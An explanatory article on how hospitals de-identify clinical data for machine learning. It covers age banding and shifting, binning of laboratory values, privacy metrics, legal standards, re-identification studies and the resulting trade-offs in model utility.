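# De-identifying clinical data for machine learning: shifted ages, laboratory values and vital signs released as ranges, and the cost to models

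## What is altered in a clinical dataset before release, and why

De-identification means altering personal records so that readers can no longer easily tell whom they describe. Hospitals do this before giving patient data to outside researchers or publishing it for training medical AI. A team that wants to predict death after surgery needs thousands of records but no names, so hospitals remove the names first. Even without a name, a record with an exact age, the dates of a hospital stay and a column of blood results may still fit only one person. Someone who already knows a few of those facts could find the record and read the rest. Working out which person a de-identified record belongs to is called re-identification.

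To make re-identifying patients harder, some hospitals also make the numbers less precise. *INSPIRE, a publicly available research dataset for perioperative medicine* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a release of about 130,000 operations at Seoul National University Hospital, with ages in five-year groups and every laboratory value and vital sign rounded to one of a few set values. The drawback is that a model trained on such data has less precise information about each patient than the doctor had.

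### One record, before and after

The table below describes an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman who has part of her colon removed. The second column shows the data the hospital holds, and the third shows what it might release.

| Field | Hospital's record | Released record | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Ruth Hallam | (none) | removal |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | 183056227 | random code |
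| Age at operation | 71 | 70–74 | age banding |
| Sex | F | F | none |
| Admission | 3 June 2023 | 14 July 2023 | date shifting |
| Operation | 5 June 2023 | 16 July 2023 | date shifting |
| Discharge | 12 June 2023 | 23 July 2023 | date shifting |
| Main diagnosis | C18.7, cancer of the sigmoid colon | C18, cancer of the colon | shorter code |
| Second diagnosis | E22.0, acromegaly | (none) | suppression |
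| Haemoglobin, g/dL | 10.3 | 10.0–10.9 | binning |
| White cells, ×10⁹/L | 11.8 | 10.0–11.9 | binning |
| Platelets, ×10⁹/L | 412 | 400–449 | binning |
| Sodium, mmol/L | 133 | 130–134 | binning |
| Potassium, mmol/L | 4.6 | 4.5–4.9 | binning |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.37 | 1.20–1.39 | binning |
| Albumin, g/dL | 3.1 | 3.0–3.4 | binning |
| Heart rate, per minute | 94 | 90–99 | binning |

Her name and record number are direct identifiers because each identifies her on its own. The hospital deletes the name and replaces the record number with a random code, so researchers can still tell when two operations belong to the same patient.

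Age, sex and admission date are quasi-identifiers: they don't name a patient, but in combination they may match only one person in the hospital that week. A patient's sodium result can also be a quasi-identifier when the person trying to identify the patient has access to it, as an insurer or laboratory with its own copy would but a neighbour would not.

Age banding would release a 71-year-old woman's age as 70–74, which is correct but imprecise. A hospital could instead shift her age by a random number, say +2, and release 73. The shifted age looks exact but is usually wrong, and anyone training a model on it cannot tell by how much. Top-coding merges all ages above some limit into one group, so it would leave her age unchanged but release a 93-year-old's as "90 or older".

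Date shifting adds the same random offset, here 41 days, to all of one patient's dates, and uses a different offset for each patient. The operation still falls two days after admission, and discharge seven days after the operation. The original weekday is lost, and with a larger offset so is the season, which matters to anyone studying weekend staffing or winter infections.

Binning replaces a measurement with a range, or with one value that stands for the range, such as 10.5 for every haemoglobin from 10.0 to 10.9. Suppression, the bluntest method, deletes data entirely. Acromegaly, an excess of growth hormone, is rare and often visible in the face and hands, so the hospital deletes the cell containing that diagnosis. If the record were more unusual, the hospital might delete all of it.

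### Counting how many patients look alike

De-identification is usually measured by k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others, so someone who knows a patient's values still has at least k candidate records.

| Record | Age | Sex | Haemoglobin | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70–74 | F | 8.0–8.9 | colon cancer |
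| 2 | 70–74 | F | 10.0–10.9 | colon cancer |
| 3 | 70–74 | F | 12.0–12.9 | colon cancer |
| 4 | 60–64 | M | 13.0–13.9 | colon cancer |
| 5 | 60–64 | M | 13.0–13.9 | gallstones |
| 6 | 60–64 | M | 14.0–14.9 | hip fracture |

If the attacker knows age and sex, the records fall into two groups of three, and k is 3. If the attacker also knows the haemoglobin range, records 1, 2, 3 and 6 are each unique, and k drops to 1 even though the data haven't changed. k always depends on a prior decision about what an attacker could know.

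The table has another weakness. Anyone who knows that a particular woman of 72 is in it learns that she has colon cancer, without finding out which row is hers. Two further measures address this. In its simplest form, l-diversity is the smallest number of different sensitive values (here, diagnoses) in any group. The women have one and the men have three, so l is 1. A dataset satisfies t-closeness if the mix of sensitive values in each group differs from the mix in the whole dataset by no more than t, so a smaller t is safer. Colon cancer accounts for four of the six diagnoses overall but all three among the women, so a third of the women's diagnoses would have to change to match the whole. The gap for the men is also a third, so t is 0.33.

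Lim and colleagues report seemingly strong privacy figures for INSPIRE: a k-anonymity of 129, an l-diversity of 58 and a t-closeness of 0.049. They counted only age band and sex as quasi-identifiers and treated the type of operation as the sensitive value. When they added in-hospital death to the quasi-identifiers, they reported only that k stayed above 2. They did not include blood results or vital signs in any of these calculations.

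### What the law requires

In the United States, the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) gives hospitals two ways to show that data no longer identify anyone. The Department of Health and Human Services calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of eighteen kinds of identifier. The wording, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, has stood since 2013 and was still in force in July 2026. The hospital removes:

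- names, telephone numbers, e-mail addresses, record and account numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and the like;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- every part of a date except the year;
- ages over 89, and any birth year that would reveal such an age, though it may merge these into one category of "90 or older".

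No item on the Safe Harbor list mentions laboratory values or vital signs. Under the list, the invented patient's dates are reduced to "2023", but her age stays at 71 and all eight measurements keep their last digit. Two provisions could still restrict what a hospital releases. The list ends with a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and the hospital must have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. A lawyer could argue that a sufficiently odd set of blood results falls under either. Still, Safe Harbor does not explicitly require a hospital to bin its sodium values. The list also provides for removing dates, not shifting them, so a hospital that wants to release shifted dates has a stronger legal case under the other route.

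Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge judges whether the risk is "very small" that an expected recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or together with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and the results. The regulation does not define "very small" numerically or prescribe a technique. When an American hospital has a legal reason to band ages below 90 or to bin creatinine, the reason is usually that its expert asked for it.

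HIPAA also allows a hospital to leave ages, dates and measurements exact if it shares the records as a "limited data set". The hospital must still remove names, street addresses and other direct identifiers, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data. The data are still protected health information, and the hospital may share them only for research, public health or health care operations.

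European law instead distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pseudonymised data can be tied back to a person with extra information, such as a hospital's list matching random codes to patients. Anonymous data cannot reasonably be tied to anyone, so the regulation does not apply to them. For years the practical question was whether a file without names was still personal data for a recipient without access to the list. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) partly answered it, in a dispute over shareholders' comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the auditors Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person.

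The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this to hospitals in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent institute that sets its own research aims. Whether those data are personal for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them, so the same file can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. To count as anonymous, the file must carry an insignificant, though not necessarily zero, chance of identification for every patient. If a few patients remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the holder handles their records separately. The file is also personal data for the institute if the institute is likely to pass it to someone who could identify the patients.

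Altered ages and measurements affect this test through what the EDPB calls resolution, the level of detail in each field. A year of birth has a lower resolution than a full date of birth, and a range has a lower resolution than an exact value. Binning does not reduce the number of fields, which the board treats as a separate risk because a record that contains more information is more likely to be unique. In its draft, the board considers that records of patients' physiological states may be hard to link to other sources, provided that many patients have similar values and the state tends to vary over time. The draft also states that an organisation should not call data "de-identified" if people in them are still identifiable, so a file that meets the US Safe Harbor standard may not qualify for the term in the EU.

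These texts are not yet final. Consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the same month, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on a wider reform that is not yet law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

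Lim and colleagues cite a 2016 South Korean government guideline as the basis for grouping the Seoul hospital's patient ages into five-year bands. *Consideration on de-identification guideline of Personal Information* (Kim, 2017) lists the guideline's methods, which include rounding, ranges, random noise and the deletion of records, followed by a check for k-anonymity. Kim, then a director at the interior ministry, called k-anonymity a good start but no silver bullet. Lim and colleagues cite no rule for releasing the measurements as ranges. They say they did so to lower the risk that someone re-identifies patients with the help of other information.

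In the first edition of their health data guideline, *보건의료 데이터 활용 가이드라인* (September 2020), South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission and Ministry of Health and Welfare exempted blood pressure, blood glucose, blood concentrations and similar readings from any separate treatment. They reasoned that two measurements of the same person by the same method may well differ, so a reading is a poor way to identify anyone. They also let researchers keep the year and month of birth, which is much finer than a five-year band, but required hospitals to delete or mask the data of patients who stood out too much. The ministry revised the guideline in 2022 and again in January 2024, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *「보건의료데이터 활용 가이드라인」 개정(안) 발표* (2024).

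The commission and the ministry recognised one exception: two parties may hold copies of the same reading, and someone may unlawfully link them. This is plausible for INSPIRE, because some of its operations also appear in VitalDB, an earlier public dataset, and the INSPIRE team itself matched laboratory measurements between the two by time. Neither dataset contains names, so a match would not identify anyone by itself, but it would let a stranger combine what the two datasets contain about a patient. The 2020 guideline also concerned pseudonymised data that a review committee releases for a stated purpose. Researchers anywhere can apply for INSPIRE, so the hospital releasing it has some reason to be stricter than the rules.

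### What a data user means by utility

A dataset's usefulness after alteration is called its utility, and people who work with clinical data mean at least three things by the term.

Most often they mean the accuracy of predictions, most commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the outcome is death, the AUROC is the proportion of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that Lim and colleagues trained on INSPIRE to predict death within 30 days of surgery reached 0.944, so it ranked about 94 pairs in 100 correctly. They take this as a sign that their alterations did little harm, but they compared the model with an earlier published one and did not report results for the same model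 trained on the same patients with exact values.

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong risks. If a model gives four patients risks of 2, 4, 8 and 40 per cent and someone halves all four, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a doctor who reads "20 per cent" for the last patient may make a different decision. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted 10 per cent risk of death will die. A model can have an excellent AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. About 1.2 per cent of the operations in INSPIRE ended in death in hospital, so a model that assigned a risk of 1.2 per cent to everybody would be right on average but could not tell patients apart, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Lim and colleagues report no calibration for their model.

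Epidemiologists care more about effect sizes, such as how much the risk of death rises with each ten years of age or each 1 g/dL drop in haemoglobin. A model can predict well and still estimate these incorrectly. For instance, if age is blurred, a model may attribute part of its effect to kidney function, because creatinine tends to rise with age.

Finally, clinicians want models they can read. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, might split them by whether their creatinine is above 1.3. A tree trained on the ranges in the invented record could not split there, because 1.3 lies inside the range 1.20–1.39. It would have to split at one edge of the range, and a doctor reading the tree could easily think that threshold reflected how kidneys work when it came from the hospital's choice of range.

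## Measuring the risk: how blood results and ages single out a patient

As with k-anonymity, an analyst decides which facts about a patient the attacker knows and counts the records that match them. According to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), the risk is one divided by that count. If five records match, a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right.

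The more exact a fact about a patient is, the fewer people it fits. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a zip code form a unique combination for about 0.04 per cent of US residents. With the full date of birth and all five digits, the share is over 50 per cent. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes how a researcher in the 1990s used the more exact combination and a voter list that cost $20 to find the Governor of Massachusetts in a file of insurance claims for 135,000 patients. An age in whole years reveals much less than a date of birth, but on its own it still sorts patients into about ninety groups.

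### Does the attacker know that the patient is in the data?

HHS describes a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five men of that age live. A colleague who knows that he is in the dataset can identify his record with certainty, because only one record fits. Someone who knows only that he lives in the region can't tell which of the five men the record describes, and has a 20 per cent chance of being right. HHS adds that an expert often can't find out that there are five such men, and may cautiously assume there is only one and delete the record.

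Specialists call the colleague's chance of success the prosecutor risk and the other person's chance the journalist risk, according to *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering*. They also calculate a marketer risk, the average over all records, for someone who tries to identify everybody and doesn't mind many mistakes. If ten records fall into groups of one, four and five, random matching within each group gets one person right per group on average, so the marketer risk is three in ten, or 30 per cent. This average doesn't show that the patient who is alone in a group has a risk of 100 per cent.

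The gap can be large in real data. *Anonymization of general practitioners' electronic medical records in two research datasets* reports an average risk of 5.2 per cent and a highest risk of 100 per cent for a set of German records. About 2.9 per cent of the records were unique within the dataset, but the software estimated that only 0.5 per cent were unique in the population. An attacker who knew who was in the file could therefore identify about 29 patients in every 1,000 with certainty, while one who didn't know could identify about five.

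Data holders differ in which of these assumptions they make. For insurance claims released in a prediction competition, *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* assumes a "nosey neighbor" who knows a patient's demographics and some of the claims, but not whether the patient is in the file. The risk is then one divided by the number of matching people in the health network's whole membership, which is larger than the number in the file. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* reports that the US research programme All of Us made the stricter assumption for its 329,084 participants, that the intruder knows the person takes part. The argument for doing so, given in *The Costs of Anonymization*, is that data that withstand the better-informed attacker also withstand the other. However, the holder has to alter the data more.

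If a hospital releases every operation it performed, anyone who knows that a patient had an operation there also knows that the patient is in the file. Releasing a random sample introduces some doubt, though not always enough to protect patients. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) examines a 10 per cent sample of Australian health billing records. A second dataset, which gave billing frequencies for the whole population, showed that some patients who were unique in the sample were also unique in the country.

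### Matching blood panels at the NIH

These calculations mostly concern age, sex, place and date. The question of whether blood results can also single out a patient arose at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it was deciding whether to remove dates from the patient data it offered its own researchers. Cimino (2012), in *The False Security of Blind Dates*, tested how much removing dates would protect the results of common laboratory panels, which are groups of tests run together on one blood sample.

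The imagined attacker has one panel of results for a named patient and looks for the same panel in a large file without names. Cimino simulated this with two collections from the NIH's research database. One held 1,624,750 blood counts from 157,932 people, each with a white cell count, red cell count, haemoglobin, haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) and platelet count. The other held 2,239,603 chemistry panels from 184,716 people, each with sodium, potassium, chloride, bicarbonate, glucose, urea and creatinine. He drew 10,000 random panels from each collection and compared each panel with the whole collection it came from, using one result, then every possible pair, and so on up to the full panel.

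The table gives the share of searches that led to the right patient and nobody else when the attacker had no dates.

| Results used | Blood count | Chemistry panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 76.0% |
| 6 | – | 96.7% |
| 7 | – | 98.8% |

With all five blood-count results, one panel in 10,000 also matched somebody else. Even that match may not have involved two different people. The two panels were a few minutes apart on the same day, and Cimino suspects that the laboratory filed one result under two record numbers.

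Knowing the date of a test mainly helped an attacker who had only a single result. It raised the success rate from 0.06 to 54 per cent for a single blood-count result, and from zero to 7.5 per cent for a single chemistry result. It made no difference for the full blood count, and raised the rate for the full chemistry panel only from 98.8 to 99.97 per cent. Laboratories usually report these tests together, so someone who has one result probably has the full panel. Removing the dates would therefore have protected almost nobody, and would have prevented researchers from studying seasonal patterns and epidemics.

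### Why a combination is so much rarer than its parts

None of these results has to be unusual. Suppose, for simplicity, that each blood-count result can take 100 equally common values and that the results are unrelated. One result then cuts the 1.6 million records down to a hundredth, a second cuts what remains to a hundredth again, and the expected number of other records that match by chance falls as follows:

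- one result: 1,624,750 ÷ 100, or about 16,000 records
- two results: 1,624,750 ÷ 100², or about 160
- three results: 1,624,750 ÷ 100³, or about 1.6
- four results: 1,624,750 ÷ 100⁴, or about 0.016
- five results: 1,624,750 ÷ 100⁵, or about 0.00016

With four results, about one panel in 60 would match another by chance. With five, it would be one in 6,000. Both figures are close to what Cimino found, but for two results the simple model predicts almost no unique matches, whereas he found 8.4 per cent. Real values aren't equally common, so a patient with a very high platelet count may need only one more result to be unique. Haemoglobin, haematocrit and red cell count also tend to rise and fall together, so someone who knows two of them learns less from the third than the model assumes.

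It takes more results from a chemistry panel to single out a patient because several of the tests have few common values. Sodium in Cimino's collection had a standard deviation of 3.5 mmol/L. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent lie within a span of 14 mmol/L, and laboratories usually report sodium in whole numbers. Bicarbonate varies just as little and chloride only slightly more. Each of these results divides the number of remaining candidates by far less than 100, but seven together are still enough to single out nearly everyone.

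The same multiplication applies to age. If a blood result leaves 160 candidates spread over 40 different ages, adding an exact age leaves about four. An analyst who checks age and sex in one calculation and laboratory values in another will miss the combined effect.

### What the NIH result assumes

Every panel that Cimino searched for was a copy of one already in the collection, so a correct match always existed. He therefore measured how well an attacker does with an exact copy of a result. A fresh blood sample from the patient would give slightly different numbers, and he says his findings do not suggest that it would match earlier or later tests.

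In a typical research file, all of a patient's results carry the same random code, so anyone who has a copy of one panel and finds it in the file can also read the patient's other results, along with any diagnoses and operations stored under that code.

The NIH Clinical Center also specialises in unusual conditions, which might make its patients easier to tell apart. Cimino answered that a large share of the results came from healthy volunteers and that almost every hospital runs these panels. He left open whether vital signs would be as distinctive. The NIH decided to keep the dates and restrict access, under terms that treat an attempt to identify a patient as scientific misconduct. Atreya and colleagues at Vanderbilt University instead altered the results.

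### Recognising a patient from the tests ordered

Even a file with no results can single out a patient if it shows which tests they had. In *Evaluation of patient re-identification using laboratory test orders*, Johnson, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) used the records of 731,850 adults at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where doctors had ordered 2,635 kinds of test. The average patient had had about 50 of them.

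The researchers first listed every kind of test each patient had had and looked for identical lists. The list was unique for 56.1 per cent of all patients, 72.3 per cent of those with tests on at least two days, and 98.4 per cent of those with tests on at least nine days. To identify someone this way, an attacker would need the patient's complete testing history at the hospital, which few outsiders have.

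In their second experiment, the researchers used much less information, only a list of ones and zeros showing which tests were ordered and which were not. They removed one day of one patient's orders from the file and compared it with that patient's remaining days and with the records of 99 other patients chosen at random. They then ranked the 100 patients by how similar their days were, on average, to the removed day. The right patient came first 25 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance, and was among the first ten 47 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

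Picking one patient out of 100 is far easier than picking one out of 731,850, and the researchers did not have the computing power to try the larger search. The 25 per cent is therefore not comparable with Cimino's 99.99 per cent. But Johnson and colleagues had removed the day whose results they used for the search, so they were recognising patients from other visits. A person with kidney disease or a transplant has similar tests repeatedly, and that pattern of tests persists when the results change.

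When a hospital replaces a creatinine of 1.37 with a range, the released file still shows that a doctor ordered creatinine. Across all tests, the filled and empty cells show the pattern of orders unless the hospital also removes rare tests or merges them into broader groups.

Johnson and colleagues tried a different remedy, a neural network that compressed each day's orders into 16 numbers. When those numbers replaced the orders, the right patient ranked first only about 5 per cent of the time, and the network could still identify which tests doctors had ordered with an AUROC of 0.94. They say the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the exact network, and a doctor could not read the 16 numbers.

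### Are laboratory values quasi-identifiers?

Cimino concluded that a blood count is in effect a biometric identifier, comparable to a fingerprint, and that HIPAA's restrictions should therefore apply to it. HHS reached the opposite conclusion in guidance it published a month after his paper. It accepted that laboratory values "may be very distinguishing" but placed them among the lower-risk features.

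According to HHS, an attacker needs distinctive information about a patient, a source that links the same information to names, and a way to connect the two files. A date of birth meets these conditions easily because it never changes and appears in public registers. But a blood glucose level changes from day to day, and laboratory reports seldom leave the health system with a name attached. South Korea's 2020 guideline exempted blood readings for a similar reason.

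In practice the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Cimino lists people who might hold a copy of a patient's results: a doctor who kept part of a record after leaving a hospital, a clinic that received a referral letter, or an insurer that asked for results before paying a claim. He adds that nobody knows how likely these people are to look for the patient in released data. Hospital staff can also look at results without authorisation. According to *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), published by the ICO, the British data regulator, health organisations had sent it more than 300 reports of unauthorised access to records that year by 12 November, some involving staff who looked up people they knew.

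Such a person already has confidential information, so the risk depends on how much the released file would add to it. A nurse who can open the whole record learns nothing from a de-identified copy, but an insurer with one blood panel from 2019 could use a match to learn about every later admission. Files that follow patients for years therefore carry the most risk.

Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026) argue for openness in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, written on behalf of EXCLI Journal, which asks authors to publish their underlying data. Three research groups had recently told the journal that their institutions' rules forbade this. In reply, the editors tried to construct cases in which a published table of laboratory values would harm someone.

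In one case, an insurer knows that a female customer born in 1963 took part in a trial and received the drug under test. If several women in the table fit that description, the insurer can't tell which one she is. If only one does, the insurer learns her HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. This harms her only if the insurer didn't already know the result and can use it against her. The editors consider this whole sequence of events highly unlikely for an ordinary table. They find it harder to dismiss when the attacker is an employer whose own staff took part in the study, or a relative who already knows a good deal. A rare genetic variant that affects a person's appearance may itself identify the patient.

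Sachinidis and colleagues conclude that authors should generally publish routine laboratory values from sufficiently large studies, and that small studies or rare findings may need grouping, fewer variables or restricted access. Their argument is a thought experiment, without measured rates. In its first three cases, the attacker uses age, sex and treatment to find the patient, and then learns the laboratory value. At the NIH, the attacker instead used the blood results to find the patient, and then learned the rest of the record. A large study protects people well against the first kind of attack, because many women were born in 1963, but poorly against the second, because a full blood count was nearly always unique among 1.6 million.

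A hospital can therefore calculate the risk separately for an attacker who has a copy of the results and for one who doesn't. For INSPIRE, k was 129 when calculated from age band and sex alone. If the hospital had released the blood values unrounded, the NIH figures suggest that k would have been 1 for almost every patient against an insurer with an exact copy of a full blood count.

### How many real attacks are there?

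El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 for cases in which someone had re-identified people, leaving out studies that only estimated the risk. They found fourteen, six of which involved health data. On average, the attackers identified 26 per cent of the records, or 34 per cent in the health datasets. The cases varied widely, from an expert witness who identified 18 of 20 people to an attack that identified one person, a governor, among 135,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the health data average is zero to 74 per cent.

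In twelve of the fourteen cases, the data had not been de-identified to any recognised standard. Only one attack was on health data that met such a standard, HIPAA's Safe Harbor. In that attack, which HHS commissioned, the attackers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013 per cent. This is the best evidence that proper de-identification works against outsiders, but it is a single test. The rate also depends on what outside information the attackers had, so it is weak evidence of the risk from an insurer that has a patient's blood count.

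El Emam and colleagues thought the evidence was too limited to show how well de-identification works. Researchers carried out eleven of the fourteen attacks, mostly as demonstrations, and may have been less inclined to publish failed attempts. Anyone who identifies patients for profit has good reason to keep it secret. The review mentions an anecdote about a banker who searched a cancer registry for people with outstanding loans.

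Newer searches have added little evidence. *Global healthcare fairness*, from 2022, reviewed 65 papers and found few reports of anyone being publicly re-identified from health data. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched publications from 2000 to November 2024 and found so few re-identification attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data. They cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016, but that count covers all kinds of data. *What is the patient re-identification risk*, a 2025 review, still relies on the six health attacks from 2011.

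UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally posted de-identified Biobank data online dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter found a consenting volunteer's diagnoses using her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, replied that this was possible only because the volunteer had supplied those details herself. He said that in 14 years Biobank had seen no evidence of anyone being identified against their will.

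Both descriptions are accurate, but friends and relatives often know someone's month of birth and roughly when they had a major operation. The reporter needed no blood results. A month later, de-identified Biobank data appeared in listings on overseas commercial platforms (Inoue, 2026, *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*). *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)*, by the campaign group medConfidential (2026), quotes Biobank's own list of the data on offer, which included age, month and year of birth, and haematology and biochemistry results. Biobank had vetted the researchers who received its data, but a buyer on such a platform could be anyone, including someone with a named copy of a participant's blood count.

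## Altering ages: merging, banding and random shifting

Hospitals make exact ages less revealing by merging the oldest patients into one group, grouping all ages into bands, or adding a random number to each age. In the earlier example, where a blood result left 160 candidates spread over 40 ages, an exact age narrowed them to about four. A five-year band would leave about 20 and a ten-year band about 40.

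### Merging the oldest patients

Few people live past 90, so an age of 97 may fit only one patient in a file. Under Safe Harbor, American hospitals merge all ages over 89 into one category. This has little effect on most studies, because younger patients keep their exact ages, but it rules out research on how patients of 90 differ from patients of 100.

The number used for the merged group can mislead users of the data. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes intensive care records in which altered birth dates make the oldest patients appear more than 300 years old. A person reading the records would notice these ages, but a program will include them when it calculates an average. If 5 per cent of the patients in a study are 92 but appear as 300, the average age rises by about ten years. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) give everyone over 89 the age of 91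 in *MIMIC-IV*, the successor to MIMIC-III. This hardly affects averages, but a user who skips the documentation will mistake 91 for a real age.

Exact intervals between visits can undo the merging. If a file shows that a patient was 87 at her first admission and came back six years later, a reader can work out that she was 93 at the second. The hospital therefore has to apply the limit to a patient's age at the last recorded visit.

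### Five-year and ten-year bands

Users can work out from a band how wrong an age can be. Someone who reads 70–74 as 72 is off by at most two years, and by 1.2 years on average if the five ages are equally common. Reading a ten-year band as its midpoint gives a largest error of 4.5 years and an average of 2.5 if the ten ages are equally common.

Bands also create artificial jumps. Five-year bands can make a 74-year-old appear the same age as a 70-year-old but five years younger than a 75-year-old. This does no harm if the edges fall where medical practice changes. If doctors treat patients differently from age 75, a band that starts at 75 keeps the two groups separate. A band of 15–19 mixes children with adults, so a hospital may prefer to split it at 18.

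Age bands of equal width suit small children badly because a newborn and a four-year-old have little in common medically. *Ten quick tips for protecting health data using de-identification and perturbation* (Lulamba, Mutemaringa and Tiffin, 2025) suggests giving ages in days up to two weeks, in weeks up to eight weeks, in months up to two years and in years after that. But an age in days next to a true admission date reveals the date of birth, so the hospital has to alter the dates as well.

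Age bands also protect patients less when they have repeated visits. A patient in the 70–74 band in March and the 75–79 band in June turned 75 in between, which narrows her date of birth to three months. A hospital can avoid this by releasing an age band for the first visit only and letting users add the time that has passed since then.

Banding often leaves some patients unique when the file contains other quasi-identifiers. In *RMS*, Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe preparing HiRID-II, a set of intensive care records from Bern, to train a system that predicts respiratory failure. They grouped age, height and weight in steps of five, merged patients aged 90 and over, and then enforced k-anonymity on those three fields and sex. The number of admissions fell from 60,503 to 55,858, a loss of almost 8 per cent. Such deletion removes people with rare combinations, such as the very tall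 or very heavy, so the remaining patients are slightly more typical than the hospital's full patient population.

### Adding a random number

Suppose a hospital instead adds a whole number between −2 and +2 to each age, with all five numbers equally likely. An attacker who knows this and sees an age of 73 has to consider everyone aged 71 to 75. This leaves five possible ages, as a five-year band does, and the average error is again 1.2 years. Shifting is therefore no more accurate than a band that gives the same protection when the attacker knows the range of the shift.

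A shift leaves each patient with a single number, which users can put straight into a formula or a risk score, and it avoids the jumps at the edges of bands. But it also moves some patients across medical thresholds. Two of the five possible draws would move a 74-year-old to 75 or above, so a rule that starts at 75 would misclassify 40 per cent of 74-year-olds.

The random shift can also be drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. *SENTINEL-Chain*, a method proposed in 2026, does this with a scale of one year. After rounding, about 39 per cent of patients keep their true age, 38 per cent move by one year and 8 per cent move by three years or more. The method then sorts the ages into broad groups such as 60–74. If ages are evenly spread, only about 6 per cent of the patients in that group end up in a neighbouring one, so nearly all the protection comes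 from the grouping.

Random shifts in age should be centred on zero. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* (2026) reports on US health records in which every patient's dates were moved back by 1 to 31 days. This preserves the intervals between dates, but shifting ages in only one direction would make the whole population look too young or too old.

### One draw per patient

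A hospital should draw one random age shift for each patient and use it at every visit. Suppose it instead draws a new shift, from −3 to +3 years, at each visit, and a patient comes twice in one week. If the file gives her age as 68 and then as 74, she must be 71, the only age within three years of both.

Even without such a revealing pair, the errors average out. The standard deviation is two years for one draw from this range, one year for the average of four draws, and six months for the average of sixteen. The errors also average out if the hospital publishes a new version of the file each year with new draws and someone keeps the old ones. Fresh draws also confuse honest users, because some patients' recorded ages fall between visits.

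### Ages near 0, 18 and 90

A random shift can make an age negative, turn a child into an adult or move someone across the age at which merging begins. The hospital needs a rule for handling these cases, and any rule will have a detectable effect on the data.

Suppose a hospital shifts ages by −3 to +3 years in a file of adults with equal numbers of patients at every age. If it changes every shifted age below 18 to 18, the released file has 43 per cent too many 18-year-olds and 29 per cent too few 19-year-olds. If it instead draws a new shift until the age is at least 18, the file has no excess of 18-year-olds, but patients who are really 18 cannot be made younger, so their released ages are 1.5 years too high on average. Drawing again is usually the better choice when a file contains both children and adults, because doses and normal laboratory values differ between them and the rule can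 keep each patient in the right group.

The hospital should first use true ages to merge the oldest patients into one group, "90 or older", and then shift only the remaining ages. If it shifts first, a 92-year-old may appear as 89 and an 88-year-old may end up in the "90 or older" group. A shift measured in years makes no sense for babies, so the hospital can shift their ages by days or weeks, or leave them in bands.

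### Should users know the range?

Lulamba and colleagues advise hospitals not to disclose the size of a shift and to secure the documents that describe the procedure, since outsiders could use them to reverse the shift. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the method and the range of possible shifts, and that only the shift drawn for each patient is secret.

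The second assumption is safer. Staff leave and documents leak, so protection that depends on a secret range may fail for every patient at once. Lulamba and colleagues describe an option with this problem, which is to move all the dates in a dataset by the same undisclosed number of days. Anyone who knows one patient's true admission date can then work out everyone else's. If the shift is drawn separately for each patient, that person learns nothing about the others. Users also need to know the range to estimate how much a shift has weakened the apparent effect of age.

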